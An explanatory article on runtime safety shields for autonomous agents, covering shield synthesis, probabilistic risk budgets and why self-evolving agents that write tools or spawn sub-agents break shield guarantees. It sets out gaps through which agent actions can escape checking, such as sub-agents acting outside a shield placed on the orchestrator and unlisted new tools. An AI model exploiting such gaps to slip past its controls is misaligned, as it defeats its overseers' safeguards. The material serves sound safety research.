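# Limits of runtime shields for agents whose behaviour repertoire keeps growing

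## What are runtime shields, and how does an agent's repertoire grow?

A runtime shield is software that checks each action an autonomous agent proposes at run time, and blocks or replaces any action that could break a rule written in formal logic. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish how programs behave. Researchers designed the first shields for reactive systems, which respond continuously to their inputs. The first work on shields for learning agents dates from around 2018, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*. Shields are attractive because the proof covers the shield, so the rule holds whatever the agent tries, and nobody has to understand or trust the agent. But the proof assumes a fixed list of actions and a fixed model of their effects. Some agents of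 2025 and 2026 write their own tools, store their own procedures and start other agents, sometimes within a single task, and it is not obvious how much of the proof still applies to them.

### Agents, actions and strategies

For a drone that delivers parcels in a town, the agent is the program that steers it, and the environment consists of buildings, wind and other aircraft. The state is the situation at one moment, such as the drone's position and battery charge, and an action is a step such as flying one block north. Wind can push the drone off course, so the same action in the same state can have different outcomes.

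A strategy, usually called a policy in the technical literature, is a rule that chooses the next action from what has happened so far. Reinforcement learning is a way to find a good strategy by trial. After each action the agent receives an observation and a number called the reward. The reward might be a large positive number for a delivery, a small negative one for each step and a large negative one for a crash. Over many flights the agent shifts towards strategies that earn more reward. To do so it must explore by trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and some of these will cause crashes. Penalties make crashes rarer but don't guarantee that the agent will avoid them, even after learning has ended and it only uses the best strategy it has found.

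A basic action is the smallest step the shield can detect and block. For a robot this is a motor command, and for a software agent it is a tool call, which is a request to run a program such as a search engine or a file editor. An agent's repertoire is its basic actions and all the strategies it can build from them. Even a few basic actions give a large repertoire. With four compass moves, the drone has 4<sup>10</sup>, or a little over a million, different ten-step sequences.

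### Blocking, judging and learning within limits

To build a shield, engineers take a model of the environment and a safety rule, and compute in advance which actions are safe in each state. An action can be unsafe because of its later consequences. For example, flying a drone into a gap is unsafe if gusts there could force a crash three steps later. A post-shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it only if it is unsafe, while a pre-shield gives the agent the safe actions to choose from.

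A temporal-logic monitor only reports whether a run of the system has kept or broken a rule. It does this by reading the trace, the sequence of events that the run produces. For example, engineers can translate the rule that the drone must not take off before it has clearance into a small state machine that starts in a "waiting" state. Clearance moves the machine to a state where every later event is acceptable, but a take-off before clearance moves it to an error state that it cannot leave. The monitor needs no model of wind or buildings, because it examines only the current run, not every possible run. But a monitor for collisions reports a collision only after it has happened, unless engineers connect it to something that can step in earlier.

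Safe exploration is a family of learning methods in which the agent typically starts from a small set of states and actions that its designers know to be safe, tries something at the edge of that set, and uses the result to enlarge it. The drone might begin by keeping ten metres from every wall, measure how far gusts push it, and then move closer. A shield can supply the limit for this kind of learning. An ordinary shield applies a precomputed judgement of what is safe, whereas a safe exploration method revises its estimate as it goes, and so needs some assumption about how far an untried action can differ from the ones already tried.

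### Rules about time

Shields and monitors need rules with an exact meaning. A common language for writing them is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs. An LTL formula combines elementary statements that are true or false at each moment, such as *collision* or *clearance*, using logical signs (¬ means "not") and operators for order in time: G for "always from now on", F for "at some point", and U for "until". The whole formula is true or false of a trace, which the theory treats as infinitely long.

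| Rule in words | Formula | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The drone never collides with anything | G ¬collision | Safety |
| The drone eventually delivers the parcel | F delivered | Liveness |
| The drone does not take off until it has clearance | ¬takeoff U clearance | Part safety, part liveness |

A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows up after finitely many events. Once the drone has hit a building, no later event can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something happen eventually. No finite trace can violate it, because a drone that has circled for a week may still deliver tomorrow. The third formula mixes the two, because the operator U also requires that clearance arrive at some point. Replacing U with the weaker operator W removes that requirement and leaves a pure safety property. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider showed in 1985 that every property of this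 kind splits into a safety part and a liveness part.

Adding a deadline to a rule can change its type. "Deliver within 30 minutes" is a safety property, the type shields usually enforce, because the rule has clearly been broken if nothing has been delivered after 31 minutes. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that when a duty to deliver has no deadline, the shield has no clear moment to step in, because the agent might have delivered on its own a little later. The shield can still block steps that would make delivery impossible, such as draining the battery halfway through the trip.

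### Three kinds of growth

Researchers use the term "self-evolving agents" for agents that turn their own experience into lasting changes to themselves. Most of this work is recent. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 108 such methods for programming agents: two from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from 2026, with the third quarter still incomplete. Only 14 of the 108 mainly change the parameters of the underlying model. The others change what surrounds it, such as stored memories, tools and the division of work among agents. These counts cover published methods in a hand-picked collection, so they measure research activity, not how many such agents are in use.

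Papers tend to classify this growth by which part of the agent changes. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), for example, lists four directions: the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow. For a shield, it is more useful to classify growth by how it affects the actions the shield has to check. The agent may find new strategies built from the same basic actions, gain new basic actions, or introduce new actors that act on their own. Training and memory mostly lead to new strategies, and tools to new basic actions. A workflow change can produce a new strategy, if it reorders the steps of a job, or a new actor, if it adds another agent.

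A drone that learns a shortcut between two towers has a new strategy, although every move along the route was on the list from the first day. Among software agents, ReasoningBank (2025) works this way. The agent judges its own past attempts as successes or failures, extracts strategies from them and retrieves these for later tasks. CODESKILL (2026) learns to turn records of coding sessions into reusable procedures, which it stores as "skills" for an agent whose model does not change. The new content is guidance on what to do when, and the agent can follow it with commands it already had. Zhou and colleagues give a measure for the resulting change in behaviour at a decision point *x*:

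δ(x) = d<sub>TV</sub>(π<sub>new</sub>(·|x), π<sub>old</sub>(·|x))

Here π(·|x) gives the probability that the agent picks each action, and d<sub>TV</sub>, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the new and old probabilities. Suppose an agent used to run the tests first 80% of the time and edit the code first 20% of the time, and a stored skill changes this to 30% and 70%. Then δ is 0.5. δ is zero when the agent's behaviour at that point is unchanged and positive when it has changed, whether for better or worse.

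New basic actions are a larger change, as when the drone acquires a gripper and can now release a parcel in mid-air. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, built a programming agent that starts with only bash, a standard command line. At each step the agent either runs a command or writes a tool, which is a script it can run afterwards. After every result, a short prompt reminds it to consider whether a new tool would help. In one case the agent wrote a file editor that, unlike the standard command for this job, warns when the text to be replaced does not exist. In another it wrote a reader for MARC files, a record format that its task involved. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as its model, the agent solved 75.4% of the 500 repair tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, against 70.6% for the same framework without tool writing. Developers therefore have a practical reason to let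 the list of actions grow. *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (2026) extends the approach beyond programming with a system that creates, reuses and improves its tools while working on open-ended tasks.

Whether such a tool counts as a new basic action depends on the level at which the shield monitors the agent. If the shield has one entry per tool, every new script is an unknown action. If it checks bash commands, it can recognise the command "run this script", but it cannot distinguish a program that reads files from one that deletes them unless it can inspect the script. A shield inside the operating system would monitor individual file and network operations, and at that level the new tool is only a new strategy. Skills can also become new basic actions. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes SkillWeaver, which turns successful past runs into reusable programming interfaces, so that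 the agent can carry out a procedure of many steps with a single call.

The third kind is new actors. The drone launches a second drone, which then picks its own moves. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models direct other agents, defines an "agent swarm" as a system where one orchestrator creates sub-agents during the run, each with its own role, model and tools. Nobody fixes the set of sub-agents beforehand, and creating one is an action like any other. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train its model Kimi K2.5 to do this. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the company's figures: up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor K2.6.

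In *OpenSage* (2026), a framework for building agents, sub-agents can create further sub-agents. Commercial products offer milder versions. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a documentation page for the company's programming product Antigravity, describes named agents that divide up a job and work in parallel. They communicate through a shared message board, and a separate verifier checks the results. A background process that keeps running after the agent has finished its task is a simpler example of an agent creating another actor. The shield may list the creation of an actor as a single action, but the new actor then chooses an open-ended series of further actions.

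### Four assumptions that growth can break

A shield needs a complete list of actions, and each new basic action makes the list incomplete. The shield has no computed verdict on an unlisted action, so its designers must choose whether to block all such actions (default deny) or let them pass (default allow). The list can also become outdated when a tool changes but keeps its name. The July 2025 survey calls a newly generated tool "often a brittle script, not a reliable function", which is why agents keep revising their tools, and a permission granted to the first version may make no sense for the fifth.

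*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Zhang and Zhang for determining whether a permission remains valid after the agent or its surroundings have changed, a problem the two call "authorization continuity". In their scheme, each permission has a description of the changes it may survive and a fixed limit on the effects it may ever authorise. A change outside the description can cancel the permission even if the requested effect is well below the limit.

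The shield also needs a correct model. If the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. Suppose that, in the model, flying north beside a certain building succeeds with probability *p* and ends in the wall with probability 1 − *p*. A gripper and a heavier parcel change how the drone handles in wind, so the old *p* is wrong, and so are the safety verdicts engineers derived from it. New actors can also make the model wrong, because a second drone is a moving obstacle that the model may not contain. New strategies seem less of a problem as long as the model covers everything the agent can reach, but engineers prune their models to keep the computation feasible. They leave out features they consider irrelevant to safety, and a new strategy may make one of those features matter.

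Labelling, which maps concrete states and actions to the words in the rule, is also a weak point. The shield can keep the drone away from anything labelled "obstacle", but it cannot ensure that a vision system applies the label correctly.

A shield must also be placed so that every action passes through it. This is easy with one drone and one control program, but harder in a system like the one *AOrchestra* (2026) describes. There, the main agent has actions such as "delegate" and "finish" and never acts on the environment directly, while the sub-agents it creates hold the tools that do. A shield on the main agent alone would check only delegations that look harmless and miss what the sub-agents do. Giving each sub-agent its own shield solves part of the problem, but each shield checks only one agent's actions, and two actions that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Researchers have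 built both central and distributed shields for groups of agents, although most verification problems for distributed systems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case.

The last assumption is that the rule covers every harm. G ¬collision forbids only collisions, which may have been most of what the drone's owners feared when it could only fly. With a gripper, it can drop a parcel on a pedestrian without colliding with anything, and even a shield that works perfectly won't prevent this. New strategies can also cause harms the rule doesn't cover, even without new equipment, for example if the drone learns to save time by flying low past bedroom windows. Recomputing the shield does not help, because a formula can use only the elementary statements its author chose. Someone first has to notice the new harm and define a statement that describes it.

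## How is a shield computed, and what does it guarantee?

Engineers compute a shield in advance, in a step called shield synthesis. This produces a table of the allowed actions for each state in the model of the environment. At run time, the shield only has to look up the current state.

### From a rule to a table of allowed actions

Engineers first write the rule in temporal logic and translate it into a safety automaton. This is a state machine, like the take-off monitor described earlier, that enters an error state once the rule is broken. They also need a model of the environment. In the worst-case version, the model lists every outcome the environment can produce for each state and action, without assigning probabilities.

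They then combine the automaton and the model into one larger machine. Each of its states records the situation in the environment and the automaton's current state, which summarises the run so far. A combined state is bad if the automaton has reached its error state.

This combined machine defines a safety game. In each round the agent picks an action, the environment picks one of the possible outcomes, and the agent loses if the game ever reaches a bad state. Wind has no wish to crash a drone, but treating it as an opponent ensures that the calculation covers every gust in the model. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid bad states forever. An algorithm finds it by working backwards from the bad states:

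W<sub>0</sub> = all states that are not bad

W<sub>i+1</sub> = { s ∈ W<sub>i</sub> : there is an action *a* such that T(s, a, e) ∈ W<sub>i</sub> for every environment move *e* }

Here T(s, a, e) is the state that follows when the agent plays *a* in state *s* and the environment responds with *e*. W<sub>i</sub> contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe for at least *i* rounds, as *GenSys* (2021) proves for its version of the algorithm. Each set is contained in the one before, so if there are finitely many states, the sets eventually stop shrinking. The set W where they stop is called a fixpoint, and it is the winning region. With infinitely many states, the loop may never end.

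*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same calculation starting from the set of bad states. It repeatedly adds "dangerous" states, where every action leaves the environment a move into the set. The computation time grows linearly with the size of the game. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) proves a similar bound for rules about short windows of a run. The work is at most proportional to the number of windows times the number of actions times the number of states.

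The last step is to keep, in each state, the actions that cannot lead out of the winning region:

Allowed(s) = { a : T(s, a, e) ∈ W for every environment move *e* }

### A small tank, worked in full

A tank has a level from 0 to 4 and overflows at 5. In each step the agent changes the level by −1, 0 or +1, though never below 0, and then the environment adds 0 or 1. The rule is that the tank must never overflow, written G ¬overflow. Its automaton stores no history, so the states of the game are the levels, with all levels of 5 or more counted as one bad state.

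W<sub>0</sub> is therefore {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. To find W<sub>1</sub>, the algorithm checks whether each level has an action that is safe against both environment moves. At level 4, the critical case, the action −1 brings the tank to 3, and the environment then leaves it at 3 or raises it to 4, so level 4 stays in the set. The same action works at every lower level. W<sub>1</sub> equals W<sub>0</sub>, so the algorithm stops after one round, and the winning region is 0 to 4. The table shows where each action can lead after the environment moves.

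| Level | After −1 | After 0 | After +1 | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 or 4 | 4 or overflow | overflow | −1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 or overflow | −1, 0 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | all |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | all |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | all |

The rule allows the tank to reach level 4, but at level 3 the shield still blocks +1 because the environment could add another unit before the agent can act again.

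A rule that depends on past actions requires a larger game. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank whose inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The automaton has to count the seconds since the last switch, and combining it with the model of the water level gives a game of 602 states. Solving this game produces a shield that stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a threshold that nobody wrote into the rule. Up to two litres can flow in each second and possibly none flows out, so opening the valve at 94 litres could bring the tank to its limit of 100 before the rule allows the valve to close again.

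### Pre-shields and post-shields

Engineers can use the table in a pre-shield or a post-shield. If the small tank is at level 3, a pre-shield offers the agent only −1 and 0, while a post-shield lets the agent choose +1 and then executes −1 or 0 instead.

A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have such "masked" versions. A post-shield works with any agent, including one that has finished training and receives no information about the shield, but someone must decide which action to substitute. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes replacement, which takes a random safe action or one from a backup controller, from projection, which takes the safe action closest to the original. It compares both with masking on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising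 a quadrotor. All three methods kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best average performance over five learning algorithms.

When a shield substitutes an action, the agent receives the reward for an action it did not choose, which can disrupt its learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action that the shield executed. Penalising the agent for the rejected action is another option. It improved training in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, but in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, penalised agents settled on a longer route than necessary. The agent that found the best route there submitted a ranked list of three actions, and the shield took the first safe one. That agent was not penalised for the others.

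The post-shield must stay on after either kind of training. The agent may have learned a strategy that includes unsafe actions, since the shield always caught them, and even penalties do not guarantee that it has dropped them all. The safety guarantee applies only to the agent and shield together, not to the agent alone.

### What the proof covers

The safety proof is a short induction. The agent starts in the winning region, where every state has at least one allowed action and every allowed action keeps the agent in the region whatever the environment does. The agent therefore never reaches a bad state and never runs out of allowed actions. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses actions, so it holds for an untrained agent, a well-trained one, or one that is trying to cause an overflow.

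Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only when allowing it would be unsafe in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far. In that environment, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice by the agent can rule out. The 2025 thesis *Towards Responsible AI* proves a matching result for post-shields.

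Both proofs assume that the environment does only what the model permits. Alshiekh and colleagues count any run in which it does something else as a win for the agent, reasoning that a shield only has to work in environments that match its model. In their hot-water example, they merge all such cases into a "paradise state" from which the agent can no longer lose. Every action then counts as winning, so the shield stops blocking anything. The guarantee can therefore lapse completely as soon as the model proves wrong, unless engineers add a fallback.

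A learning algorithm that is certain to converge on the best strategy without a shield will also converge with one, because the environment and the shield together form another environment of the same mathematical type. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this holds only if the shield's restrictions and corrections stay fixed over time.

### When no action is safe

Suppose the small tank is exposed to surges, so that the environment can add 0, 1 or 2. At level 4, even −1 may now end in an overflow, so the algorithm removes level 4 from the set. Level 3 could rise to 4, which is no longer in the set, so the next round removes level 3 too. The sets shrink from {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} to {0, 1, 2, 3}, {0, 1, 2}, {0, 1} and finally the empty set, so the winning region is empty and no shield can enforce the rule. Even if the agent starts with an empty tank and drains it at every step,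 four surges in a row will make the tank overflow.

More generally, no shield can give the guarantee if the starting state lies outside the winning region. Engineers can then change the system, for example by fitting a larger drain, or accept a weaker guarantee. Krasowski and colleagues note that developers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable accidents caused by others as violations.

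An agent can also start inside the winning region and leave it during a run if something happens that the model did not include. Engineers define a fallback for this case in advance, such as braking or landing. The fallback may be the best available response, but the proof no longer covers what happens after the agent leaves the region.

### Shields that accept a small risk

Asking for less often means accepting a small probability of failure. A probabilistic shield uses a model with probabilities, a horizon of *h* steps and a threshold ε. It allows an action if the risk of reaching a bad state within the horizon is at most ε, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The risk follows from a recursion:

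risk<sub>h</sub>(s, a) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′ | s, a) · r<sub>h−1</sub>(s′)

r<sub>h</sub>(s) = min<sub>a</sub> risk<sub>h</sub>(s, a)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′, and r<sub>h</sub>(s) is the lowest risk the agent can achieve from *s* with *h* steps left. If *s* is a bad state, r<sub>h</sub>(s) is 1 for every *h*. For any other state, r<sub>0</sub>(s) is 0.

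Suppose the environment adds a surge of 2 to the small tank with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.9. With one step left, the minimal risk is 0.1 at level 4, because a surge causes an overflow even if the agent plays −1, and 0 at all lower levels. The risks for two steps are computed from these values. For example, if the agent plays +1 at level 3, the tank rises to 4. It then overflows at once with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays at 4 with one step left, so the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

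| Level | Risk of −1 | Risk of 0 | Risk of +1 | Allowed at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | all |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all |

At level 4 no action meets the threshold. The shields in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) then permit only the least risky action, which here is −1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by comparing each action with the safest one available. Its shield might, for instance, allow any action with up to twice the minimal risk, so it always leaves at least one action. But in a bad enough situation it will permit very dangerous actions.

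A shield's guarantee depends on the horizon as well as the threshold. Over an unlimited time, four surges in a row are certain to happen, so every action in this tank would have a risk of 1. Designers therefore choose a finite horizon, such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery. The threshold applies to each decision separately, so an agent that takes a permitted risk at every step can exceed ε over the whole run. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the total risk and leave unchanged every strategy that respects that limit.

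### Two experiments with delivery drones

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates both types of guarantee with a simulated drone that learns to deliver packages on a grid. In the first experiment, a second drone shares the airspace. The researchers modelled it as an opponent that tries to collide with the learning drone, and gave the learning drone a pre-shield with an absolute guarantee. They compared this with the same learning algorithm without a shield, averaging over five runs. The shielded drone never collided with anything and learned the task much faster. The unshielded drone eventually reached a similar reward, after many collisions. The proof already rules out collisions if the model is right, so the faster learning is the more informative result. It happened because the shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

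The second experiment has wind instead of an opponent. In each cell there is a 5% chance that the wind pushes the drone in a given direction. The researchers used a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05, and their charts cover about 400,000 training steps. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them, and with a threshold of 0 it flew around them. The drone learned faster and earned a higher reward with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 than with a threshold of 0 or no shield.

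In this example, a moderate shield did not reduce performance, but a complete ban on risk did. Both experiments used small grids whose rules the researchers knew, so they do not test how a shield performs with a faulty model.

### From circuits to Python libraries

Shield synthesis began with hardware. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to enforce a few critical rules on circuits too complex to verify. Earlier enforcement methods halted a program or delayed its actions, but a circuit must produce an output at every tick, so their shield corrects a wrong output immediately. They tested it on a traffic-light controller for the crossing of a highway and a farm road. In rare circumstances, a planted bug switched the green light straight from one road to the other. The shield turned both lights red for that one step, then let the controller continue.

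These shields must enforce the rule and keep their corrections short. After a violation, the shield may override the circuit for at most *k* steps in a row. If a second violation occurs during that period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the rule but no longer limits its interference. For some rules, no value of *k* works. Suppose a rule requires a circuit to follow one of two output patterns forever, and the circuit's first output fits neither. The shield has to choose a pattern without knowing which one the circuit will follow, and if it chooses the wrong one, it may have to override the circuit indefinitely.

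Bloem and colleagues timed shield synthesis for nine sets of rules for a bus arbiter, the part of a chip that decides which component may use a shared connection. The quickest took 0.1 seconds, and three were unfinished after an hour. Of the two sets whose automata had 12 states, the one with three output signals took 0.1 seconds and the one with seven did not finish within the hour. The rules also differed, so the outputs may not be the only cause, but the number of possible output combinations doubles with each added signal. The researchers did not expect long synthesis times to matter in practice, because critical rules tend to be few and simple.

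In a 2018 conference paper, Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to learning agents and added the model of the environment. Each shield for which they report a computation time took two seconds or less, including those for two grid worlds, a simulated car and the hot-water tank. The car's shield only needed data on which walls were closer than 60 pixels. The shielded car never crashed, whereas an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

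Larger problems required shortcuts. Jansen and colleagues applied probabilistic shields to the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. A full model of one maze has about 10<sup>50</sup> states. Leaving out the dots, which don't affect safety, reduces this to about 10<sup>12</sup>. They also looked only ten steps ahead and treated each ghost separately, which split the work into many models of about a million states each. The computation for the largest maze still took almost six hours on a single processor core.

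In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, it raised the share only from 1% to 7%, and with four the agent won no games with or without the shield. The ghosts could take more than ten steps to surround the player, and a shield with a ten-step horizon does not detect such a trap until it is too late to escape.

Some of this work has since become general-purpose software. *TEMPEST* (2021) computes shields for models with probabilities, and *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) handles hybrid systems, which mix continuous quantities such as speed with discrete switches. Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy in 2026 because few reinforcement-learning researchers were using shields. Before that, TEMPEST users had to parse its output and connect it to their training code by hand. TempestPy computes the risk of every action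 in every state once, before training, and then applies the shield through a standard Python interface.

The experiments used two small grid worlds, with five runs per setting. In one, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava and has a 10% chance of slipping. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept violations rare, while the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In the other, the agent must pass an adversary that patrols a fixed route, although the shield's model assumes the adversary makes the worst possible moves for the agent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, while the shielded one reached its goal without being caught.

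TempestPy can generate the model for grid worlds of this kind. For anything else, the user has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. The software also stores every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces.

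## Does the guarantee hold for new strategies built from the same actions?

If a shield has an absolute guarantee, the guarantee holds for new strategies built from the same actions. The shield's table lists the allowed actions in each state, regardless of the agent's strategy. Even a strategy that nobody had imagined when engineers computed the table is a series of moves that the computation covered.

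### One proof for every strategy

The induction proof for absolute shields already covers any change of strategy, because every permitted action keeps the agent in the winning region, however it was chosen. The proof holds even if the strategy uses memory or random numbers, or changes completely over time.

In the small tank, with levels 0 to 4 and an inflow of 0 or 1, the table permits 12 combinations of level and action, each with two possible outcomes. Checking these 24 cases proves the rule for infinitely many strategies, including one that keeps the tank nearly empty and a later one that stores as much water as it can. The later strategy needs no approval because, as Heck and colleagues note, an absolute shield leaves every safe strategy unchanged.

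The proof still requires a correct model, a correct reading of the state, and a shield that every action passes through. For example, if a faulty gauge shows level 3 when the tank is at 4, the shield permits the action 0, and the tank can overflow in the same step. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that when sensors reveal only part of the state, computing strategies is hard or undecidable, although engineers can sometimes compute a cautious shield that permits only some of the safe actions.

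A new strategy does not change any of these conditions, but it can reveal that one of them was already false. It can also make a shield fail if the shield's guarantee is weaker than the absolute one.

### Small risks that add up

A probabilistic shield applies its threshold to each decision separately, so permitted risks can add up over a run. Suppose an action carries a 10% risk of a crash each time the agent uses it, and a safe alternative is always available afterwards. A shield with a 10% threshold permits the action each time. An earlier strategy that used the action once had a 10% risk of crashing, but a new strategy that uses it four times has a risk of 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 34%, under the same shield.

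*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses a similar example, with a limit of 0.1 over four steps, and considers two stricter designs. A shield could forbid the action after the agent has used it, but such shields are hard to compute and restrict the agent because of risks it has already survived. A shield could also forbid the action altogether, but in other environments this would leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe strategies exist. The review favours permitting the action every time, and acknowledges that the agent may then break the overall limit.

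In one of Heck and colleagues' tasks, an agent serves as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. An agent that pursued only reward reached a bad state with probability 47.9%. Adding a per-step shield with a limit of 1% did not change that probability, because the shield blocked no actions.

They use a short example to prove that no shield can enforce a total limit and also permit every strategy within it. The environment tosses a coin, and after either result the agent can choose between a safe action and one that certainly ends in disaster. The limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. A strategy that takes the disastrous action only after heads respects the limit, and so does one that takes it only after tails. A shield that permits both strategies must allow the disastrous action after either result, because its decision can depend on how the coin landed but not on what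 the agent would have done after the other result. It therefore also permits a strategy that ends in disaster every time.

Heck and colleagues instead build a shield from the agent's own proposals. At first it allows only the safest actions. After each episode it adds the choices that the agent proposed, provided that even the worst strategy the enlarged shield permits stays within the risk limit. In the battery task this held the risk to about 1% and allowed 79% of the agent's actions. The shield blocks a risky new strategy at first and may allow it in a later episode. But each added choice uses up some of the permitted risk. In the coin example, once the shield allows the disastrous action after heads, it can never allow that action after tails, so an agent's early choices can block a better strategy that it discovers later. Updating the shield during an episode would break the guarantee.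 Each disastrous choice in the coin example would look acceptable on its own, so the agent could take one whichever way the coin landed.

### A budget for risk

Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *ProSh*, give the agent a budget that falls as it takes risks. Their method needs no model of the environment. It relies on a "backup critic", a learned function Q<sub>b</sub>(s, a) that estimates the lowest expected future cost after action *a* in state *s*. The cost could be 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else. An agent with budget *x* proposes a probability P<sub>a</sub> for each action, together with an amount y<sub>a</sub> that it reserves for the consequences. The shield accepts the proposal if

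y<sub>a</sub> ≥ Q<sub>b</sub>(s, a) for every action *a*, and Σ<sub>a</sub> P<sub>a</sub> y<sub>a</sub> ≤ x

The agent must therefore reserve enough to cover the minimum cost of each action, and the average reservation must fit the budget. If it does not fit, the shield shifts just enough probability to the safest action. When the agent reaches the next state s′, its budget becomes

x′ = Q<sub>b</sub>(s′) + (y<sub>a</sub> − Q<sub>b</sub>(s, a)) / γ<sub>c</sub>

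Here Q<sub>b</sub>(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the new state, and the bracket contains whatever the agent reserved beyond the minimum. The discount factor γ<sub>c</sub>, slightly below 1, makes later costs count less.

Consider again the action with a 10% crash risk, with a budget of 0.1 and ignoring the discount. Using the action once requires reserving 0.1. If the agent survives, its new budget is 0 + (0.1 − 0.1) = 0, and from then on the shield permits only the safe alternative. The total risk is 10% instead of 34%. If the agent takes the safe action first, it keeps the full budget for later.

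The safety theorem applies to every strategy that passes through this shield, at any point during training. If the starting budget x<sub>0</sub> covers the critic's estimate of the minimum cost, then

expected cost ≤ x<sub>0</sub> + 2Δ<sub>b</sub> / (1 − γ<sub>c</sub>)

where Δ<sub>b</sub> is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. The second term can be large. With γ<sub>c</sub> = 0.99, an error of only 0.01 adds 2 to the bound. The largest error may also lie in a state that no earlier strategy has visited, where engineers have no data with which to measure it. And because the theorem limits the average cost, a single run can still exceed the budget.

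In the full version of their paper, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) tested the method on six simulated robot tasks against five other learning algorithms, with three random seeds each. In two tasks with a speed limit, the agent stayed under its cost limit throughout training. In two tasks where a robot circles inside a boundary, the agent stayed under the limit after a short initial period. In the two hardest tasks, where the robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, the average cost stayed below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it. The only algorithm that reliably kept to the limit in these two tasks earned almost no reward.

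The researchers prove that their shield need not sacrifice reward as the critic becomes accurate, but only for deterministic environments. Chance makes a difference because an agent with a risk budget of 0.5 before the coin toss has 0.5 after either result, and can't save it all for heads. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) let the agent divide its budget among the possible next states before it knows which one will occur. It can assign 1 to heads and 0 to tails, which averages 0.5. They prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield admits every strategy within the limit and no others. This is compatible with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, which covers shields that use only the agent's choices so far, because here the agent must also commit in advance to how it will divide its remaining risk budget.

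### States that earlier strategies never reached

Suppose the drain of the small tank jams whenever the water reaches level 4, so that the action −1 has no effect there, and the engineers' model omits this fault. A strategy that keeps the water at level 2 or below will never reveal it. The shield may run for years without an overflow, but that record is no evidence about level 4. If the agent then learns to store more water and reaches level 4, it plays −1 as the shield requires, and the next unit of inflow makes the tank overflow.

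Probabilistic models have a less visible form of the same weakness because engineers often estimate the probabilities from data. If a drone has passed a corner ten times and the wind has never pushed it into the wall, the simplest estimate of that risk is zero. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues instead use a range called a Clopper–Pearson interval. At 95% confidence, ten passes without a crash are compatible with a risk of up to 31%, a hundred with up to 3.6%, and a thousand with up to 0.4%. For a manoeuvre that nobody has tried, the range is 0 to 100%. The researchers compute the shield assuming the worst probabilities within these ranges. If the true probabilities lie within them, the safety guarantee holds for every strategy that obeys the shield.

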